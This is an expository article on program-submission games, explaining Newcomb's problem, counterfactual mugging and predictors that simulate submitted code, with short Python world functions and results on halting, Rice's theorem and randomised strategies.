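# Program-submission games with a predictor that simulates the submitted code

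## Newcomb's problem and what it means to simulate a program

A program-submission game, or program game, is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program is then run, and its output becomes the player's action. The actions and payoffs come from an underlying game or decision problem, called the base game. Decision theorists and game theorists are interested in these games because anyone who has a program can run it more than once. A predictor, or another player's program, can run it and act on the result before the outcome is settled.

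Program-submission games with a simulating predictor draw on two lines of work. One began in 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a being that predicts people's choices. The other concerns players who submit programs that can read one another. It includes work by Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium", in 2004. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) trace one idea through all four works: a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

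### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one whose content depends on a predictor with an excellent record of forecasting what people do in this situation. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), but the predictor has already acted and can no longer change what the boxes hold.

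| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the fact that people who take one box nearly always find $1,000,000 in it, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory (EDT), under which a player chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on choosing it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the player chooses. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. If R is 0.9, these values are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better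 than a coin toss.

The argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box already either contains $1,000,000 or is empty. If it contains the money, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it yields $1,000 more in either case. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, the player should take both boxes. Let p be the player's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher. The same p applies to both acts because the player's choice cannot change what the predictor did earlier.

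Nozick rejected the obvious reply that dominance reasoning has no force when the states are correlated with the acts. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's *Scientific American* column for March 1974, printed his reason. Suppose a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he carries the gene. His choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but doesn't affect it. Nozick also conceded that a clear case doesn't settle a hard one just by resembling it. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem looks so much less clear.

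One-boxers reply that they leave with $1 million and two-boxers do not, an argument known as "why ain'cha rich?" The usual answer, which Spencer gives in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, is to compare only people who faced the same boxes. Among those who faced a full opaque box, the two-boxers left $1,000 richer than the one-boxers, and the same is true among those who faced an empty one. On this view, the predictor gave one-boxers a better opportunity, and they failed to make the most of it.

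The ex ante optimal policy is the rule one would choose to commit to before the predictor makes its prediction. In Newcomb's problem, that rule is to one-box. A binding commitment made before the prediction helps to cause it, so CDT and EDT both recommend committing. They disagree only about what an uncommitted player should do after the prediction has been made.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. According to Gardner's column, of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with an attempted solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean toward taking both. Spencer cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which roughly 55% of respondents took a side, and about 60% of those would take both boxes.

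### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

Newcomb's problem has one player. The standard two-player base game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
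| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. Defecting dominates because it gives a player 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, each does worse than if both had cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone to defection goes from 3 to 5. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting, so that is not an equilibrium either. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although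 both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

There is a Newcomb-style argument for cooperating anyway. If my opponent thinks much as I do, then my cooperating is evidence that they will too. Kovarik and colleagues, following Douglas Hofstadter, call this "superrationality". They point out that it is generally right if and only if one-boxing is, because it relies on a non-causal link between the two choices. When programs can read or run one another, there is a causal link, because the program I submit can affect what my opponent's program does. A two-boxer can accept that as a reason to cooperate.

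### Source code, simulation and forecasting

Source code is the text of a program, a finite string of characters in some programming language. The input is the data that the program receives, and the output is what it returns. This short program could play Newcomb's problem:

```
def player(situation):
    n = 0
    while n < 10**100:
        n = n + 1
    return "one box"
```

It receives a description of the situation, ignores it, counts up to 10^100 and returns "one box". It is deterministic, meaning that its text and its input together fix its output. Run it twice on the same input and it gives the same answer twice. A program that consults a coin flip lacks this property, unless one counts the result of the flip as part of the input. (Nozick kept coins out of Newcomb's problem by decree: a predictor who expects the player to choose at random leaves the opaque box empty.)

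A program halts on an input if it eventually stops and returns something. The program above halts, though no physical computer would last long enough to finish running it. Without the line that adds 1 to n, it would loop forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input.

Source code is text, so one program can take another's source code as input. It can search that code or compare it with other text. It can also simulate the other program, which means running its code on a chosen input to see what it outputs. A predictor for Newcomb's problem can then be a program that receives the player's source code, runs it on a description of the two boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the output is "one box".

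A program can also work with its own source code. The rules of the game may supply the code as an extra input, or the programmer can make the program reproduce it. To do this, the programmer stores most of the program inside itself as a quoted template with a gap, and adds an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Carrying out that instruction reproduces the whole source code. Howard's self-recognising program for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on this kind of self-reference. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, later generalised it, using a fixed-point theorem from computability theory to show that some programs can recognise similar programs as well as exact copies, which allows more kinds of program to cooperate.

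Simulation is the most direct way to predict what the counting program will return, and it requires no understanding of the code. It gives the exact answer for the input tested, provided the simulated copy receives everything the original will receive. But it can take as long as running the program itself, which here means 10^100 rounds of counting, and it gives no answer for a program that never halts.

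Inspecting the text takes far less work. A quick search finds a single return statement, which returns "one box". But text is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Renaming the variable n changes the source code without changing the output for any input. In a longer program, the words "one box" might be in a line that never runs.

The remaining method is to prove a statement about the program. Here the proof is short. Each pass raises n by 1, so the loop must end, and the program can then only return "one box". This proof covers every possible input and avoids a computation that would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. However, a proof can be hard to find, and some true statements about programs have no proof in whatever formal system the forecaster uses.

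### Whether the predictor is a coherent idea

Newcomb's problem stipulates an accurate predictor but leaves out how it works. Many people have suspected that no such predictor is possible. Thirteen of the 148 letter-writers called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more said that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. The complaints in Gardner's column include the physical objection that the predictor would have to know in advance about every light signal that will reach the player's eyes, and the free-will objection that choices which can be predicted almost with certainty are not real choices.

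Philosophers have raised related doubts. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything one would naturally take the problem to specify. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes alongside Mackie, dismisses ever more "baroque explanations" of the predictor's powers. He asks instead for a full description of a decision problem and a convincing explanation of how a rational person in it could come to have the conditional probabilities that the argument for one-boxing needs. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, go further and argue that the set-up generates a regress that leaves the problem ill-formed, so there is nothing to solve.

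Neal only partly answers the challenge for human players. A predictor who sorted people into categories and knew how each category tends to choose could plausibly beat the 0.5005 threshold without exotic technology. He sees no way to reach accuracy near 100% except by simulating the player's thoughts in detail. The philosopher David Lewis called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence" in 1979. But quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person and their surroundings, and Neal suspects that even a slightly inaccurate copy of some people would often choose differently.

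None of these obstacles arises when the player is a deterministic program. The predictor can copy its source code exactly, and its input can be a short text instead of a stream of light signals. This also answers Bermúdez's challenge, because anyone who knows the rules can see that the prediction matches the action because both are the output of the same code on the same input. To check whether the game is ill-formed, one can write all of it as code and see whether it finishes running. Kovarik and colleagues recommend studying artificial agents because one can specify such scenarios in full detail, but they warn that intuitions about them may still mislead.

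How much this helps with the original puzzle is debatable. Neal agrees that a predictor could easily duplicate an AI on a standard digital computer, run the copy in the same artificial environment and forecast its choice perfectly. He calls this an interesting problem but not the standard one, which asks how humans should decide, and he is not sure the right answer is the same for both. The choice also shifts to the submitter, the person or system that picks the program, who acts before the predictor does. Submitting a program that one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the dominance argument does not apply at that point, and CDT and EDT both favour submitting such a program.

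## How to write a decision problem as a program-submission game

A designer who wants to turn a decision problem into a program-submission game has to settle four things before anyone submits a program:

1. The set of allowed programs. The simplest games admit only deterministic programs that always halt, because programs that flip coins or run forever complicate the prediction.
2. The inputs. Each input is a short text describing what the player would know at the moment of choice, such as "full" for a player looking at a full box.
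3. The predictor's rule. It specifies which input the predictor runs the program on, and what the predictor does with the output.
4. The world function. This is a program that takes the submitted program as its argument, plays the whole game and returns the submitter's payoff.

The world function contains the predictor's rule, so the game is complete once that function is written. The submitter then looks for the allowed program p with the largest world(p). This is usually easier than it sounds because many programs behave alike. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. A deterministic program that can receive k different inputs and return m different outputs has one of m^k policies, however long its code is. Newcomb's problem has one input and two outputs, so the submitter is choosing between two policies.

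### Newcomb's problem in eight lines

```
def world(agent):
    situation = "an opaque box and a box with $1,000"
    opaque = 0
    if agent(situation) == "one box":      # the prediction
        opaque = 1000000
    if agent(situation) == "one box":      # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The world function calls the agent twice. The first call is the predictor's simulation, and its output determines whether $1,000,000 goes into the opaque box. The second call is the real choice, which determines whether the submitter gets only the opaque box or both boxes. Both calls pass the program the same text, so a deterministic program gives the same answer each time, and two of the four outcomes in the usual payoff table cannot occur.

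| First call (prediction) | Second call (choice) | Payoff | Can a deterministic program earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| two boxes | two boxes | $1,000 | Yes |
| one box | two boxes | $1,001,000 | No |
| two boxes | one box | $0 | No |

Writing the problem as code forces the designer to settle details that the story leaves open. In the code above, any output other than "one box" counts as taking both boxes, so a program that returns "no thanks" earns $1,000. The inputs matter much more. If the designer passed "prediction" in the first call and "choice" in the second, a program could one-box on "prediction", two-box on "choice" and collect $1,001,000. There would be four policies instead of two, and the predictor would be wrong about two of the four.

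Replacing a one-boxing program with a two-boxing one changes the output of both calls, so the dominance argument does not apply to the submitter. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) extend this reasoning to the agent making the choice, defending a theory in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure rather than a single physical act. They argue that imagining two-boxing while the prediction stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer to 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. This reasoning is more contentious for a program that is already running than for its submitter.

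### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before choosing. The program now has two possible inputs, "full" and "empty", so there are four policies. The predictor needs a more careful rule, because the program's choice may depend on whether the predictor filled the box. One workable rule is to fill the large box exactly when the program would one-box given the input "full".

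```
def world(agent):
    large, seen = 0, "empty"
    if agent("full") == "one box":
        large, seen = 1000000, "full"
    if agent(seen) == "one box":
        return large
    return large + 1000
```

The last column of the table below gives expected payoffs when the predictor has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what the rule requires.

| Output on "full" | Output on "empty" | What the program receives | Payoff | Expected payoff, 99% accuracy |
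|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | "full" | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| one box | two boxes | "full" | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| two boxes | one box | "empty" | $0 | $10,010 |
| two boxes | two boxes | "empty" | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With an exact predictor, the first two programs tie, because they differ only in what they do when the large box is empty, and neither ever finds it empty. With the 1% error rate, both occasionally do, and the program that then takes the $1,000 does better. The figures follow from a calculation by Yudkowsky and Soares, who also work out what evidential and causal decision theorists would do when they see the full box. Both would take the extra $1,000, so an accurate predictor leaves the large box empty and they get only $1,000.

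The predictor is correct about the third program, even though the program one-boxes and the large box is empty. The predictor forecasts only what the program would do on "full", and the world function never runs the program on "full" outside the simulation.

A designer might object that this isn't what people mean by an accurate predictor, and might require the prediction to match what the program does on the input it actually receives. Under this rule, the large box is full if the program one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes, whatever it has just seen. The following function lists the states of the box that satisfy the requirement:

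```
def correct_states(agent):
    found = []
    if agent("full") == "one box":
        found.append("full")
    if agent("empty") == "two boxes":
        found.append("empty")
    return found
```

For the program that always one-boxes, the only correct state is "full", and for the program that always two-boxes, it is "empty". For the program that two-boxes on "full" and one-boxes on "empty", neither state is correct. If the predictor fills the box, the program takes both boxes, so the predictor should have left it empty. If the predictor leaves it empty, the program takes one box, so the predictor should have filled it. More computing power doesn't help, because no correct prediction exists. For the program that one-boxes on "full" and two-boxes on "empty", both states are correct, so the rule doesn't determine whether it earns $1,000,000 or $1,000.

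The program with no correct prediction came up in 2009 in the comments on *Formalizing Newcomb's*, a post by cousin_it (2009), the pen name of Vladimir Slepnev, on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work began. Paul Crowley suggested one-boxing if and only if the large box is empty, in reply to the possibility that the predictor cheats by moving the money after the choice. This policy leads to a contradiction only when the predictor has to commit before the choice.

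Another commenter in the same thread, orthonormal, proposed a predictor that refuses to offer the game to anyone whose behaviour would make its prediction contradict itself. Slepnev objected that this limits how rational a player is allowed to be. JGWeissman replied that reasoning that ends in a paradox was not going to win anyway. In a program-submission game, the designer can exclude a program that causes such a contradiction from the allowed set, or specify a payoff for it. The conditional rule needs neither change, because it depends only on the response to "full" and gives each of the four programs exactly one payoff.

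The same structure covers some threats. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has an artificial agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has built a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. The world function runs the agent on the input "virus released". If the output is "pay", the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. If the output is "refuse", the researcher does not release the virus and the agent loses nothing, so the best program refuses.

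### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case where the best program sometimes loses money and gets nothing back. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. (Nesov had the coin the other way round.)

```
def world(agent):
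    heads, tails = 0, 0
    if agent("heads") == "pay":
        heads, tails = -100, 10000
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

A program that pays on "heads" is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a program that refuses is worth $0. This world function averages the payoffs over the two sides of the coin, so the comparison assumes the submitter cares about expected dollars. Someone who minded losing $100 far more than they valued winning $10,000 would need different numbers in the code.

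On tails, the player makes no choice. The program runs only inside the predictor, on an input describing a toss that landed heads. In Newcomb's problem the simulated call and the real call happen in the same game, whereas here each toss leads to only one of them. Nesov intended this to be awkward for a human player, who learns of the arrangement only after losing the toss and so cannot commit to paying beforehand. A submitter hands in the program before the toss, which effectively commits them, and can see that paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing.

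As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than chance. Let a be the probability that it gives $10,000 on tails to a program that would pay, and b the probability that it gives $10,000 on tails to a program that would refuse. On average, paying costs $50 and brings in an extra $5,000 × (a − b), so it is the better policy whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01.

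Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's post, objected by inventing a second predictor, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. No-mega doesn't ask the player to choose anything. Suppose the player meets No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise. If the program responds to "heads" the same way in both cases, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

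The objection shows that a program is best only relative to a world function. It doesn't show that paying is a mistake in Nesov's game, because No-mega doesn't appear there. A submitter who is unsure which of several games they are in has to average over all of them, and how much a bizarre game affects the result depends on its probability and its stakes.

### Where the world program came from

Counterfactual mugging was also one of the first decision problems to appear on LessWrong as code. Wei Dai (2009) wrote it as a short Python program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The program starts the player with $100, then calls the player's decision algorithm S if the coin lands heads and a prediction of S if it lands tails. Paying gives an average final balance of $5,050 and refusing gives $100, so the difference is again $4,950.

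Dai's larger proposal was to treat the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. To find out what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z, one traces how the universe program would run differently. Differences can arise even where the program doesn't visibly call S, because if another subroutine always gives the same output as S, a change in what S returns changes that subroutine's output too. Dai left open how an algorithm should form beliefs about mathematical facts it can't work out, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about a program.

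*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) reduces the idea to two functions: agent(), which returns a number that stands for an action, and world(), which calls agent() and returns a payoff. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, world() calls agent() once to set the contents of the opaque box and once to determine the choice, as in the eight lines above. He credited the underlying ideas to Nesov, Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and claimed only the formalisation.

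In a program-submission game, the agent is an argument of world(agent) because somebody outside the game chooses which program to submit, and the payoff varies with that choice. Slepnev's world(), by contrast, takes no argument. The agent is already part of the world, both programs are fixed, and the payoff is a constant that one could in principle compute at once. He wanted to know how such an agent could meaningfully consider actions it won't take, and his answer was to have the agent search for proofs about its own output.

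Soon afterwards, Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) changed one line of Slepnev's code so that the predictor calls a separate program, agent2(), instead of agent(). The two programs compute the same output, but their code may look nothing alike. Anyone who thinks the agent controls only the visible call to agent() will hold the output of agent2() fixed and conclude that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Nesov thought this misread the problem, because the agent has to work out for itself which parts of the world depend on its decision.

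To predict any program that might be submitted, the predictor has to take the submitted program as its input. Suppose a designer instead wrote agent2() into the world function in advance, and it always returned "one box". It would correctly predict every one-boxing program, but a submitter could win $1,001,000 by submitting a two-boxing program.

### Payoffs that depend on behaviour or on text

Each world function so far does nothing with the agent except call it. A designer could also pass it the agent's source code and pay according to the text:

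```
def world(agent, source):
    if "two boxes" in source:
        return 0
    return 1000000
```

This function pays nothing to a program that always one-boxes but contains the words "two boxes" in a line that never runs. It pays $1,000,000 to a program that joins "two " to "boxes" and returns the result.

Payoffs are behaviour-only if the world function gives the same payoff to any two allowed programs that produce the same output on every input. Any world function that can only call the agent on those inputs and use its outputs meets this condition. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) builds a similar condition into its formal definition of a decision problem. The agent has a policy π₀, and other actors, called dependants, have policies that are functions of it, π_j = F_j(π₀). A dependant whose function returns π₀ is in effect a copy of the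 agent, as the predictor's simulation is in Newcomb's problem. Because F_j takes a policy as input, not program text, the definition does not distinguish an exact copy from a different program that acts the same way in every relevant situation.

The point bears on an old complaint by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, that Newcomb's problem punishes people for being rational. They also argued that one can construct a problem to punish any decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this second claim. For example, a predictor could scan people's brains and fine everyone who follows CDT, or reward only those who pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, and they count Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff doesn't depend on how a player arrives at one-boxing.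 Slepnev had made the same point in the 2009 thread, arguing that once a predictor punishes people for how they reason, it might as well reward only the irrational.

The words "in the problem at hand" exclude more games than the behaviour-only condition does. No-mega responds only to behaviour, but to behaviour in a different game, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not count a loss there as a fault in a decision theory. However, it is hard to tell from code whether two situations belong to the same game. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem runs the program on "full" even if the box turns out to be empty, and counterfactual mugging runs it on "heads" even if the coin lands tails. No-mega's world function also runs the program on a situation that never arises. Whether that situation belongs to the same problem depends on how the designer describes the problem, not on the code.

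Yudkowsky and Soares found another difficulty with their own definition of fairness. A game could contain a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows their theory, and punish any player who takes the same action as the copy. The payoff depends only on what the player does, so the game passes the behaviour-only test. Yet Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think Fiona's result should be compared with a rival's result in a game that contains a copy of the rival, but they know of no general way to construct such counterparts, and their theory still lacked a precise definition of fairness.

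A submitter has less to complain about than Fiona, who can't stop being Fiona, because someone who reads the rules can submit a program that does the opposite of what she does. Similarly, if payoffs depend on the program's text and the rules ban the phrase "two boxes", the submitter can leave it out. But such payoffs make it harder to learn from the game, because a program may win because of how it is written rather than what it does. When payoffs depend only on behaviour, renaming a variable never changes the result, and comparing programs means comparing policies.

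In a two-player game, a program's source code can affect payoffs even if the designer never looks at it. The other player's program helps determine the submitter's payoff, and the rules may let it read the submitter's code. For example, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself will defect against a rival that behaves identically but has one variable renamed. A designer who wants to prevent this can let programs run each other without letting them read each other's code.

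## How to make the prediction exact

Running a submitted program predicts its choice perfectly if four conditions hold: the program is deterministic, it receives the same input in both runs, it halts, and the predictor has time to finish its run before filling the boxes. The eight-line version of Newcomb's problem assumes all four. If the rules don't enforce one of them, a submitter who notices can sometimes make money from it.

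### Giving both runs the same input

This program beats the eight-line game without using any randomness:

```
calls = 0

def agent(situation):
    global calls
    calls = calls + 1
    if calls == 1:
        return "one box"
    return "two boxes"
```

The variable `calls` keeps its value from one run to the next. The program therefore returns "one box" when the predictor runs it and "two boxes" when the choice counts, and it earns $1,001,000. Both runs receive the same text, but the stored count is a second input that the designer overlooked. The submitter could also use a clock, because the prediction always happens first, or a network connection, or anything else the program can read that differs between the two runs. The designer can prevent this by starting a fresh copy of the program each time and giving it only a fixed text.

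Coin flips are also a kind of hidden input. Suppose a program reads a bit from a hardware random number generator and one-boxes if the bit is 1. The two runs read separate bits, so their outputs agree only half the time. The designer can fix this by recording random bits in advance and giving both runs the same record. The output then depends only on the program's text and the record, which are identical in both runs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) uses a similar method for games between programs. Each program receives a shared random sequence as an argument, so a program that simulates another can control which random numbers the simulated program receives.

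A program that only looks random needs no such treatment. Neal gives the example of a person who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person probably doesn't know the answer until they do the sum, so the choice feels random to them, but anyone who copies the whole procedure will get the same result. Pseudorandom number generators in ordinary software are predictable in the same way, as long as the predictor also copies the starting value.

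### Limiting how long a program can run

If a program loops forever, the predictor never gets an answer and the game never ends. The usual fix is a step limit with a default move. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies this rule to yes-or-no decisions by counting a failure to answer within a set number of steps as "no". Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain point. In Newcomb's problem, the natural default is taking both boxes.

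The same limit has to apply to the simulation and the real run. Suppose the predictor stops the simulation after a million steps and counts no answer as two-boxing, while the real run has no limit. A program that one-boxes after two million steps finds an empty box and earns nothing. If the predictor counted no answer as one-boxing instead, a program could idle for two million steps, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. The limit should count steps rather than seconds, because a faster computer runs more steps per second.

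This version of the game enforces all the conditions:

```
def world(program):
    situation = "an opaque box and a box with $1,000"
    bits = random_bits(1000000)
    prediction = run(program, situation, bits, 1000000)
    choice = run(program, situation, bits, 1000000)
    opaque = 0
    if prediction == "one box":
        opaque = 1000000
    if choice == "one box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
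```

The function `run` starts a fresh copy of the program, passes it the text and the recorded bits, and returns "two boxes" if the copy hasn't stopped after a million steps. Reading a bit takes at least one step, so the record can't run out. The prediction now equals the choice for every program, so the designer could skip the second run and use the first output twice.

The predictor also has enough time, because the second run doesn't start until the first has finished. A predictor of a human player would have to work faster than the player thinks. Neal suggests simulating the player on a computer that runs faster than real time. He also mentions slowing down time for the player, for instance with a strong gravitational field. Known physics allows this, but he calls it utterly impractical.

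No general method can always forecast a program's answer at least as quickly as the program runs. Lloyd shows this by adapting a 1960s proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. He numbers all the programs and gives each a time limit T. If some method could forecast any program's yes-or-no answer within T, one could write a program g that takes a number k, forecasts what program k would answer when given k, and returns the opposite. Since the forecast takes no longer than T, g would also finish within the limit, so it would be one of the numbered programs. Given its own number, g would have to return the opposite of what it returns, which is impossible. The method must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

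Lloyd's proof shows that a method which works for every program must be slow for some of them. This is weaker than his conclusion that nobody can "short cut the decision making process". Many individual programs do have short cuts. The program in the first section that counts to 10^100 before one-boxing has one, because a short proof shows what it will return. But a predictor that has to handle whatever people submit needs enough time for a full run.

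### Why no method can forecast every program from its text

Without a step limit, a forecaster that works for every program is impossible, however much time it has. The reason is the halting problem. Suppose someone had written a function halts(source, text) that always reported correctly whether the program with that source code halts on that text. They could then write this:

```
def contrary(source):
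    if halts(source, source):
        while True:
            pass
    return "one box"
```

When contrary runs on its own source code, it loops forever if halts returns True, and stops and returns "one box" if halts returns False. Either way halts is wrong, so no such function can exist. *Undecidability everywhere?* presents the same proof with a program called PREDICT in place of halts, and concludes that some physical prediction tasks are undecidable too, since people can build physical devices that run any program.

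A predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to find out whether a program one-boxes, which may sound easier than finding out whether it halts. But consider the following program, where q is any program and x is any input to it:

```
def player(situation):
    q(x)
    return "one box"
```

This program one-boxes if q halts on x, and otherwise returns nothing. A method that could tell from any program's text whether it one-boxes could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, generalises this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

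Despite these theorems, a predictor can forecast what a halting program will do by running it. The theorems rule out a method that gives a correct answer for every program, including programs that never halt. Simulation gives no answer for those, and even after a billion steps the predictor can't in general tell whether a program is about to finish or will run forever.

If every submitted program halts, simulation is enough. But the designer can't just admit the programs that halt and reject the rest, because Rice's theorem also covers whether a program halts on a given input. A step limit avoids this problem by stopping any program that reaches it. The designer can also require a restricted programming language in which the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop begins. Every program in such a language halts, although it may take a very long time.

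A designer who wants to exclude programs whose choice depends on random bits faces a similar problem, because Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine in general which programs these are. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* instead checks whether a program accesses its private random bits. On a simple model of a computer, this means watching for an instruction that reads the memory where the bits are stored. The check is stricter than necessary because it also catches a program that reads a bit and ignores it.

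A predictor that is allowed to make mistakes can do better. According to Lloyd, every forecasting algorithm must still fail some fraction of the time, but better algorithms can lower that fraction. In the 2009 thread that cousin_it started, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Rice's theorem rules out predicting every possible computation, but not predicting people. He thought people might not be very hard to predict, since they seem strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem. He is right about the theorem, but how predictable people are is a question for psychology.

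### Randomising against the predictor

Recording the random draws works only if the designer controls where they come from. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out that an AI agent might have a source of randomness nobody else can predict. They therefore distinguish pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the action the program will actually take, from mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probability of each action.

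One example is a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Pure-strategy simulation reveals its next move, so the simulator wins every time. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the three probabilities, which give the simulator no advantage. But if the submitter makes the random choice first and then submits a program that always plays the chosen move, either kind of simulation reveals that move. To hide its move from mixed-strategy simulation, the program has to randomise while it runs.

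Now suppose a program in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor runs one simulation with its own random draws. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, adds up the four possible outcomes:

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The fourth outcome, one-boxing with an empty opaque box, pays $0, so it adds nothing to the average payoff. That average rises steadily with p and is highest at p = 1, so the best program always one-boxes. A program that tosses a fair coin earns $500,500 on average.

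The predictor is always right if both runs use the same recorded draws. With probability p, both runs return "one box" and the program earns $1,000,000. Otherwise, both return "two boxes" and it earns $1,000. With separate draws, the predictor is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half for a fair coin. The formula for the average payoff is the same in both cases, because the $1,000,000 depends only on the first run and the extra $1,000 only on the second.

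Randomising does earn more than always taking only the opaque box if the predictor knows the program's probabilities and predicts whichever act is more likely. Let p be the probability that the program takes only the opaque box. If p is 0.501, this predictor always fills the opaque box. The program collects the $1,000,000 every time and takes the other $1,000 in 49.9% of games, for an average of $1,000,499. Lowering p toward one half raises the average toward $1,000,500. If the predictor leaves the box empty when p is exactly one half, no program reaches that average, so there is no best value of p.

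The predictor is right only 50.1% of the time against this program, but no predictor that knows only p could do better. The predictor loses money because it fills the box even when one-boxing is only slightly more likely than two-boxing. A designer can fix this by making the predictor fill the box with probability p or put exactly p × $1,000,000 inside. Either change restores the formula under which one-boxing with certainty is best. Neal observes that filling the box with probability p also preserves the disagreement between EDT, which recommends p = 1, and CDT, which recommends p = 0. But the predictor's accuracy can then be as low as one half.

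Neal also shows how randomising can undermine the puzzle. If half of all players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, a predictor that can perfectly tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full whichever way the random choice comes out, so that player's act is no longer evidence about what is in the box.

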